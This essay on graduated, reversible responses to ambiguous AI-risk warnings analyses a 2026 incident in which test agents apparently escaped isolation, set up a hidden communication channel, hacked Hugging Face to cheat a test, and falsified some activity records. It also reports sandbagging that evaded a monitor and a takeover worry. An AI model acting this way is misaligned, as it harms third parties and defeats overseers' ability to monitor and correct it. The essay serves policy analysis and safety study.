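# Graduated and reversible responses to ambiguous warnings of AI risk

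## The problem of acting on a warning that may be false

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that oversee them, keep receiving signs that a system may be dangerous, such as a test score, an odd log entry, a security breach or a letter from an outside researcher. Few of these signs are conclusive. Before knowing if the danger is real, whoever receives one has to decide whether to restrict the model, hold back its release or stop training it, and can err by doing too much as easily as by doing too little.

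With a response ladder, the people responsible make much of that choice in advance. They agree on a series of increasingly strong measures, which for AI run from extra reporting to a halt in training. They tie each measure to a level of evidence and set the conditions for lifting it. Nuclear regulators, weather services, health agencies and stock exchanges have long used graded alarms. AI companies have published partial versions of such ladders since 2023.

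### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, programs that take long series of actions with little human direction, and had loosened their usual safeguards to see their full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both limits, exchanged messages, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as part of an effort to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents in the unauthorised exchange and about 700 in the attack.

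Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The known damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*).

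People who agree on all of this disagree about what it is evidence of. Some outside experts saw mainly a failure of containment at one company. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had "not gone rogue": it had a task, and it cheated. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought that OpenAI had neither sealed nor monitored the test environment particularly well. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the testing itself normal and said that OpenAI should probably have cut the test machines off from the outside world altogether. If they are right, the remedy is better walls and better monitoring. (This need not be a calming view. Saxe also expected people to look back on the incident as an inflection point in AI safety, because models had become able to turn a botched test into real damage.)

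Redwood Research, a safety research group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, also found fault with the models themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the group described the behaviour as score-seeking misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued a high score regardless of what their developers intended, and not as part of a longer-term scheme. That makes reinforcement learning (RL) a suspected cause. RL is a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, often while using tools. It strengthens whatever earns reward, including cheating that the grader fails to catch. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rising rate of such cheating in a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training went on to reinforce it. Better containment would not remove that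 tendency, so OpenAI would also have to change how it trains its models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave the broadest interpretation of the affair. He argued that a group of more capable agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He also warned against treating the affair as "the failure of one company", since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. On this view the whole industry has to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training for a few weeks. The 6-to-12-month figure is a worry about how fast capability will grow, which nobody has measured, and it assumes that misalignment stays as bad as capability rises.

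Woodward spoke in July, before any outsider had read the agents' recorded reasoning. Wijk and colleagues later read it and found agents joining the attack while recognising that it lay outside their assigned task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents simply did what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had already objected in July that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

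Other findings support a fairly narrow diagnosis. For 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from this group. An agent's behaviour when stuck on a task with no answer may be poor evidence of how the same model behaves in ordinary work. The agents also gained nothing by the attack, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never built into its grading.

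*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The July agents fall into the first group. The essay also asks whether a smarter version would have tried to cover its tracks. This is a concern because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale.

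Further study has not settled the matter. OpenAI's technical post-mortem is 37 pages long and the independent analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI also changed its view as it learned more. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the episode as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

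A warning is ambiguous when the evidence fits more than one cause, the causes call for different responses, and some of those responses have much greater drawbacks than others. A company that waited for agreement on the cause of the July attack before responding would still be waiting while newer models were in training.

### The evidence dilemma and the four outcomes of an alarm

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage.

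One problem with waiting is that the evidence may not improve, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for this. Results in tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Companies keep much of what they know to themselves. The models' abilities also keep changing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they define as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Although the July incident did not meet that definition, since OpenAI stopped the runs, it came only five months after that judgement.

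Several AI companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests of new models did not show that the models would help novices develop biological weapons but could not rule it out. The companies released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. This is precautionary activation, in which a company applies the protections for a given level of danger because it cannot rule that level out, without waiting to confirm it.

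Any rule for responding to warnings has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the danger is real and whether anyone acts.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone responds** | **Hit.** The cost is that of the response, plus whatever harm it fails to prevent. | **False alarm.** The cost is that of the response, its side effects, and some of the trust that the next warning will need. |
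| **Nobody responds** | **Miss.** The cost is the full harm, which may be impossible to undo. | **Correct silence.** The cost is only that of keeping watch. |

When people decide whether to act on a warning, they don't know if the danger is real, so they cannot tell a hit from a false alarm if they respond, or a miss from a correct silence if they don't. Hindsight helps less than one might expect, because a response that works prevents the harm that would have proved it necessary. A company that delays a model and then sees no disaster has learned little about whether the delay was needed.

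A developer can also miss a real danger despite having evidence of it, if the people who can act on that evidence don't receive it or understand what it means. In late May 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out part of its infrastructure, the company opened a security incident. OpenAI later admitted that the leaders who handled it did not know that the agents had built a communication channel, or why it mattered. Staff closed the openings they knew of and resumed testing, but by 8 July agents had re-established the channel.

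For a given quality of evidence, acting on weaker signs means fewer misses and more false alarms. If the only available response is drastic, each extra false alarm does a lot of harm, so decision-makers will tend to wait for strong evidence, which may come too late if the danger is moving fast. They can also fail by taking the drastic step on weak evidence, as the United States did in 1976.

### One decision for everything: swine flu in 1976

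In January and February 1976 an influenza virus infected about 200 young men at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Richard Krause, who had become director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases only weeks before, recalled in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the disease was mild apart from one or two deaths. The virus was alarming because scientists thought it was a direct descendant of the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The last influenza pandemic had been in 1968, and another seemed due soon. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written by two insiders of the later vaccination programme, cites the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who wrote in February 1976 that influenza pandemics came every 11 years.

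That warning was ambiguous because it came from a single outbreak, in one place, of a virus whose relatives had been deadly. The government responded by making a vaccine, and a senior health official told Congress in the spring of 1976 that the goal was to vaccinate 95 percent of Americans. Injections began on 1 October, and some 45 million people received them in about ten weeks.

The swine flu virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Meanwhile, doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and sometimes fatal condition, and the government stopped the programme. The introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 study of these decisions, recounts that the new health secretary took office in early 1977 and found withheld stocks of influenza vaccine awaiting a decision on their release.

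Neustadt and Fineberg faulted the government for tying two separate steps together, not for taking the warning seriously. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios, a radio producer, that producing the vaccine could be seen as a kind of insurance, but the decision did not separate this from trying to immunise the whole public. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, had suggested at the time that it might be better to make the vaccine and hold it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way, because one should be conservative about putting foreign material into the bodies of 200 million people. He was a quiet man and did not press the point, and other members later remembered only vaguely that he had mentioned stockpiling.

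Stockpiling a vaccine and vaccinating people have different consequences if the warning is false. If no pandemic comes, the government has wasted money on a stockpile, and it can keep the doses or throw them away. But it cannot undo an injection, and when millions of healthy people receive one, even a rare side effect will harm some of them.

Officials had a serious reason to move at once. The next flu season was only months away, and stockpiled doses protect nobody if the virus spreads faster than clinics can give them out. That supports starting injections at an early signal, such as the first confirmed spread outside the base, but not starting them without any signal. Each quiet week after February was evidence against a pandemic, and the original decision set no point at which officials would weigh that evidence and could stop at stockpiling the vaccine.

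### From a tripwire to a ladder

In AI, the idea of choosing a response before the warning arrives goes back to if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop them in 2023, described them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. A company promises to have specified protections in place if a model has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development until those protections are ready. Regulators could require the same by law.

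Karnofsky gives an example of an if-then commitment that applies if a model has what he calls a tripwire capability. Such a model can advise a malicious person, step by step, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

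Part of the appeal is political. People who expect the capability soon can accept the promise because they expect it to bring protections soon. People who expect the capability late or never can accept the promise because, until then, it requires little more of them than running the tests. The two groups still have to agree on what would count as crossing the line, but not on when that would happen.

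Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model can help untrained people build a biological weapon, which is to let them try. Companies therefore use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from having the capability, while one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, meaning that the company acts when tests suggest the capability is near, without waiting until it is clearly present. This gives the company more time but causes more false alarms, since some models that trigger the early response will prove harmless.

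If-then commitments are now the core of frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most frameworks are voluntary, and many have more than one level. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that they describe, a "High" capability requires safeguards and security controls, while a "Critical" capability requires OpenAI to halt further development until it meets a stricter standard.

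A response ladder extends a single tripwire to several levels, or rungs. Each rung has a measure, a trigger that puts the measure into force, and a step-down condition, which is the evidence or date at which the measure is relaxed or ends.

With a single tripwire, a company that finds a worrying but inconclusive result must either respond in full, as if the tripwire had been crossed, or carry on as before. A ladder of graduated responses lets it act on weak evidence by taking intermediate measures, such as running further tests or holding a release for a few weeks, that are worthwhile even if the evidence proves misleading. Because a false alarm on a low rung does little harm, the company can set that rung's trigger low and use the time gained to find out which reading of the warning is right.

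The other addition is a way to lift precautions if the warning turns out to be mistaken. In Karnofsky's example, a pause ends when the protections are ready, but a ladder also needs an exit for false warnings. Without one, every precaution could become permanent, and people who foresee that will resist taking it. Reversibility also helps in choosing between measures. A company can lift a hold on release in a day, but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download. That difference favours the hold when the evidence is unclear.

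Graduated responses don't help against a danger that arrives all at once. A ladder of responses works better than a single tripwire only when evidence arrives in stages, with enough time between them to act. In OpenAI's case it did arrive in stages. The first stray message between agents dates from 12 May, the first unintended internet access from 26 May, the outage from 4 July and the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 July. A low rung triggered by the late-May observation could have required the team to report it to the security leadership and pause similar tests until someone had worked out what the agents were doing. This would have somewhat delayed an internal research programme, and OpenAI would have had about six weeks to find out whether the delay was justified.

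## The measures, from added reporting to a training halt

The graded list of measures for released AI models goes back to *Deployment corrections* (2023) by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper covers what a company should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It sorts the options into five categories, drawing on incident response in cybersecurity. A company can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can cap how often people use the model. It can remove or weaken functions, for example by filtering out anything that looks like malware or a viral genome. It can forbid certain uses, such as those where a failure would do serious harm. Finally, it can shut the model down.

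These categories are only roughly in order of severity, since blocking one abuser is milder than slowing everyone down. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to combine them. They suggested that companies start gentle measures, such as output filtering, on slight evidence and reserve shutdown for strong evidence.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) presents the same list as a spectrum. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes similar steps for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies can follow the code voluntarily to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. If a company that follows it cannot judge a model's risks acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must then add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead.

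Most of the safety measures that people propose for AI could not serve as steps in a graduated response. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents, and the two largest groups were testing and auditing, and risk management. Companies should do much of this work all the time, whatever the current evidence of danger.

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote only about released models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI, so no restriction on customers would have stopped them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes between people misusing a model and a model taking unauthorised actions by itself, which can happen during development as well as after release. (Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for its hacking ability.) A third danger is that someone steals the model's weights.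 Most measures help with only one or two of these dangers.

### Reporting and testing

The lightest response to a warning is to tell someone who can act on it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (text available on Counsel Stack), requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident-reporting laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies following the EU Code have 2 to 15 days to report incidents, depending on severity, but the Code doesn't cover models that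 a company uses only for its own research, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

Reporting takes some staff time and may embarrass the developer, though California limits the embarrassment by exempting the reports from its public records law. A developer cannot take back what it has disclosed. Reporting alone does not stop the danger, and a 15-day deadline is long for incidents that unfold over a few days.

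A developer can also test more. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, companies choose trigger points in advance, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or widening access, at which they run quick extra evaluations. More thorough testing takes longer. OpenAI took just over three weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was.

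Testing can cause the damage that the developer is worried about, because testers often lower a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did before the July attack. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases of model activity exceeding a test's intended limits. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the setup, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Lieu's office. A company that responds to signs of hacking ability by ordering more hacking tests should strengthen the containment first. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that they were slowing testing while they upgraded their security, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

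### Closer monitoring and tighter security

Among the milder measures, monitoring is the main one against a model that misbehaves by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company set up after the July attack. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

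Even if everyone keeps to these times, an agent may act for up to an hour before anyone stops it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour in 2012. Automatic stops, which OpenAI uses in the released version of Astra, are faster but interrupt some legitimate work. Monitoring also misses what its detectors don't recognise. A patient attacker or a sufficiently capable model can spread out its steps so that no single one looks alarming.

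OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the agents it monitors, meaning the computation they do to produce output. The percentage varies a lot between workloads and applies only to monitored agents, not to all of OpenAI's computing. A spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the extra compute comes first out of OpenAI's own research budget. OpenAI could stop monitoring at any time, which makes it one of the easiest measures to reverse.

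Tighter security for the weights protects against theft. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was published the day after the company decided it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The immediate steps it describes included stronger weight protection and encryption, isolated test environments, and restricted access to networks and tools. The isolation also limits what a misbehaving model can reach. These measures do not affect a customer who misuses a model through an ordinary account.

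A company can announce such controls in a day, but needs weeks to move its work over to them. Eleven days after that announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not been moved, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company can relax the controls later if they prove excessive, but introducing them too late does not recover weights that someone has already copied.

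### Limits on who may use a model, and for what

A company can keep a model on the market and restrict its most dangerous functions. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would first give Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then widen access for people defending computer systems through a programme called Daybreak Blue. O'Brien and colleagues would describe this as an allowlist of approved users combined with a restriction on capabilities. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Anthropic did something similar in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model.

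Such limits reduce misuse without eliminating it. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden cyber requests. The company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. Because some requests still got past Astra's own refusals, OpenAI adds separate filters and looks for abuse afterwards. Attackers may also get around an allowlist by taking over an approved account.

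Much of the burden of restricted access falls on legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits will also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might pause or stop long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends largely on whether attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. If they can't, it gives defenders time to repair systems, but otherwise it mainly holds the defenders back.

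The company can impose or lift these restrictions within minutes, because customers reach the model through its servers. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests, and agents built on its model become much more useful, including to people running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts that limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards against a repeat.

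Limits on the developer's own use of its models address a danger that restrictions on customers do not. Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Fairly soon, it restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. In August it also paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security standard.

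The developer can start this measure within hours and lift it piece by piece. It does not address products already on the market. It hinders research, including safety research, because studying a model's misbehaviour requires running the model. OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. Outsiders may never learn that such a restriction exists, or that a company has dropped it.

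### Holding back or withdrawing a model

A deployment hold keeps the public, including would-be abusers, away from a model. It does not stop the model from misbehaving inside the company, and it may increase that danger if staff use the model more heavily while they wait. The hold takes effect at once because the company only has to withhold the model. The company loses sales and perhaps customers, and the public waits longer for any benefits from the model. Staged release spreads these losses out, and OpenAI tried it as early as 2019 with GPT-2.

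So far, companies have mostly imposed holds on themselves. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Withdrawing a released model is much harder. O'Brien and colleagues give two examples of early withdrawals. Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that had begun to produce offensive messages, after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, which made things up, after three days. Few people relied on either. But when businesses have built products on a model, removing it can break those products and send customers to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths.

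Preparation reduces the disruption from withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve a contractual right to withdraw a model and agree on a fallback with safety-critical customers. The fallback might be an older model, conventional software or a human operator. An older model won't help if it has the same fault, and customers may neglect to build the backup their contract requires. A developer can also withdraw a model from most users but keep it available to a short list of essential ones.

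Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk in other ways, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

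Withdrawing a model ends misuse through the company's own service. Copies of the weights held by others still work, and the model keeps running inside the company unless the company shuts it off there too.

### Pausing some or all training

Pausing selected training keeps a model from becoming more capable or learning worse habits while people investigate. If the suspected cause is RL, as it was after the July attack, a company can stop RL and let other work continue. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety.

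A training pause is technically easy to reverse because a developer can stop a run within minutes and continue it later from a saved copy. The main drawbacks are delay and expensive hardware that stands idle or does less useful work. A pause also does not change existing models. If a model has learned to cheat, the developer still has to retrain it, go back to an earlier copy or contain it.

A halt of all frontier training would go further than OpenAI went in August, when smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI used those runs to check how models behaved and whether its new safeguards worked. A complete halt would also stop many of the experiments that could show when it is safe to resume, so a workable version would probably exempt small, closely monitored runs.

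The other weakness of a training halt is that a company can halt only its own training. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios, but such a pause would need many companies and governments to agree. In August, US lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Even a worldwide training halt would leave existing models running, and any danger they already pose would remain.

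### What experts expect the measures to achieve

Little direct evidence exists on how well these measures work. The broadest study of expert opinion is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024). They took 27 measures from the literature, several of them, including limits on risky capabilities, from O'Brien and colleagues. They then invited 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to take a survey. The 76 who completed it rated, on a five-point scale, whether each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, the weapons and public health risks, and harmful bias. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

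Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent of the experts agreed that incident reporting and sharing security information would be effective, more than for any other measure. The range was 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before release and 62 to 87 percent for outside audits before release. Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits in their lists of ten measures. The measure closest to a training halt was a set of red lines, drawn by a third party, at which a company must immediately stop development or deployment, and 51 to 78 percent thought it would be effective. At least 91 percent considered each measure technically feasible. Access limits depend on knowing who the users are, but checking customers' identities was the most doubted measure, with 9 percent thinking it infeasible.

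The study does not establish that reporting works better than stopping, because the experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Under those assumptions a report leads to action, but in practice it may go unread. Only 8 percent of the respondents worked in industry, against 17 percent of those invited, so people who would have to carry out the measures had little influence on the results. The four risks did not include a model escaping its developer's control, and none of the 27 measures specifically limited a developer's own use of its model. The study also left out most of the measures' costs. Uuk and colleagues caution that experts who called a measure effective did not necessarily favour adopting it.

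### The limits of reversibility

A company can lift almost any of these measures, but it may not be able to return to where it would have been without them. The measures also may not reverse what happened before they began.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a step that can't be reversed, since nobody can recall them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their scheme, and under the EU Code a company's duty to secure the weights ends when it publishes them. An open or leaked model can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past a rival company's filters, and the rival has to withdraw its own, more capable product. It therefore makes sense to delay publishing weights while a warning is unresolved, even if the company sees no reason to restrict other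 access.

Dependence builds up more gradually. Withholding a model for a month before release disappoints people who were looking forward to it, but withdrawing it a year after release interrupts hospitals, businesses and other software, and some of those customers will not come back. Acting on a given warning therefore does more damage the longer the model has been on the market. This favours a short hold before release over a plan to withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

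AI companies have most reason to fear that these measures will lose them time to rivals. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a cautious company would put itself at a disadvantage by restricting its model while less careful competitors went ahead, and that open models might soon catch up and make the restriction pointless. If a warning proves false, a company that halted training can restart the next day, but its competitors keep the weeks they gained. Extra monitoring slows a company only slightly, while a long halt by one company alone could lose it the lead. If a less careful competitor then takes the lead, the halt may also have made the world less safe.

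The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | Time to start | Main cost, and who bears it | What remains after lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reporting | Hours to days | Staff time and some embarrassment for the developer | Recipients keep the information |
| Added testing | Days to weeks | Compute and delay for the developer; possible damage to outsiders if containment fails | The results, and any damage done during a test |
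| Closer monitoring | Days to weeks | About 20 percent on top of the inference compute monitored, in OpenAI's estimate | Almost nothing |
| Tighter weight security | A day for the first controls, weeks for the rest | Engineering work and slower research for the developer | Almost nothing; it cannot recover weights stolen earlier |
| Vetted users or reduced functions | Minutes to days | Lost or interrupted work for legitimate users, including defenders | Flaws that defenders did not fix in time |
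| Limits on the developer's own use | Hours | Delayed research, including safety research | Lost research time |
| Deployment hold | Immediate | Lost sales for the developer; later benefits for the public | Some lost customers and market position |
| Withdrawal of a released model | Minutes to hours, longer with an orderly fallback | Broken products for customers; lost income and reputation for the developer | Customers who have left; copies of open weights stay in use |
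| Pause of selected training | Minutes to hours | Idle hardware and later models for the developer | A few weeks' delay relative to rivals |
| Halt of all frontier training | Hours for one company; far longer for an agreement among many | Delay to the developer's whole programme, including safety experiments | Possibly a lost lead, if rivals continue |

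## How evidence is graded and matched to a measure

A company with ten or so possible measures still needs a rule for when to use each one. The rule has to assign a grade, such as "High" or "Critical", to very different kinds of evidence, and then match that grade to a measure. AI companies draw mainly on capability tests, expert judgement, misbehaviour they observe in their models, incidents that affect outsiders, and forecasts, all of which can be misleading.

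### How evidence can mislead

A capability test gives a model tasks and counts how many it solves. The score can understate what the model can do if, for example, testers give it poor tools or only one attempt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability. Anthropic (2026), in its published history of changes to its safety policy, acknowledges that some early tests left out basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step.

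Safety training can also lower the score. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions does badly on a test made up of them, although an attacker who got past the refusals would have its full ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a 60-question test of the unwritten know-how behind biological weapons. Astra scored 63 percent, below the 80 percent that OpenAI watches for. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct, the score rose above that level to 90 percent, a difference of about 16 questions.

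Other flaws make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had met some of those vulnerabilities in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. In a protein-design test that OpenAI has since retired, some unfinished versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test software.

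A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag to test whether it could do so undetected. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of ability, not inclination, since OpenAI asked for the behaviour. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged on its own.

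Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. After the July attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and added a decoy that let a model try to break into the surrounding systems and skip the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried the decoy in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way when it sees no sign of a test. The system card lists test awareness as one of the limitations of these results.

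Experts can notice things that a score leaves out. When OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, it succeeded after 29 hours. The supervising experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. But expert judgement is slow and hard for others to repeat, and the experts often work for the company whose model they are judging. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

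Misbehaviour and incidents are at least real events, but how many a company finds depends on how hard it looks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. A company with no known incidents may have safe models or poor records. The damage an incident does is also a weak guide to the danger, because it depends partly on what the agents happen to reach.

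Forecasts are the only evidence available before a model has the ability in question. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's models solved 27 percent of the company's hacking exercises in August 2025 and 76 percent by November, and that the company warned future models could reach its High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. The forecast held up well, but nobody could have checked it when OpenAI had to start preparing.

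### From evidence to required measures at three companies

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections, but differ in how developers decide that a model has reached one.

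OpenAI's procedure is the most explicit. Its framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before running its automated tests, the company sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. Crossing one does not decide the grade, which reflects a judgement of all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the results and may recommend treating the model as having reached the dangerous level, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or outside testing.

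The grade then determines the measures. A model rated High in biology needs protections against misuse before release, and tighter security. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. At Critical, safeguards are also mandatory during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The 2025 framework did not specify them, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on that version, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level.

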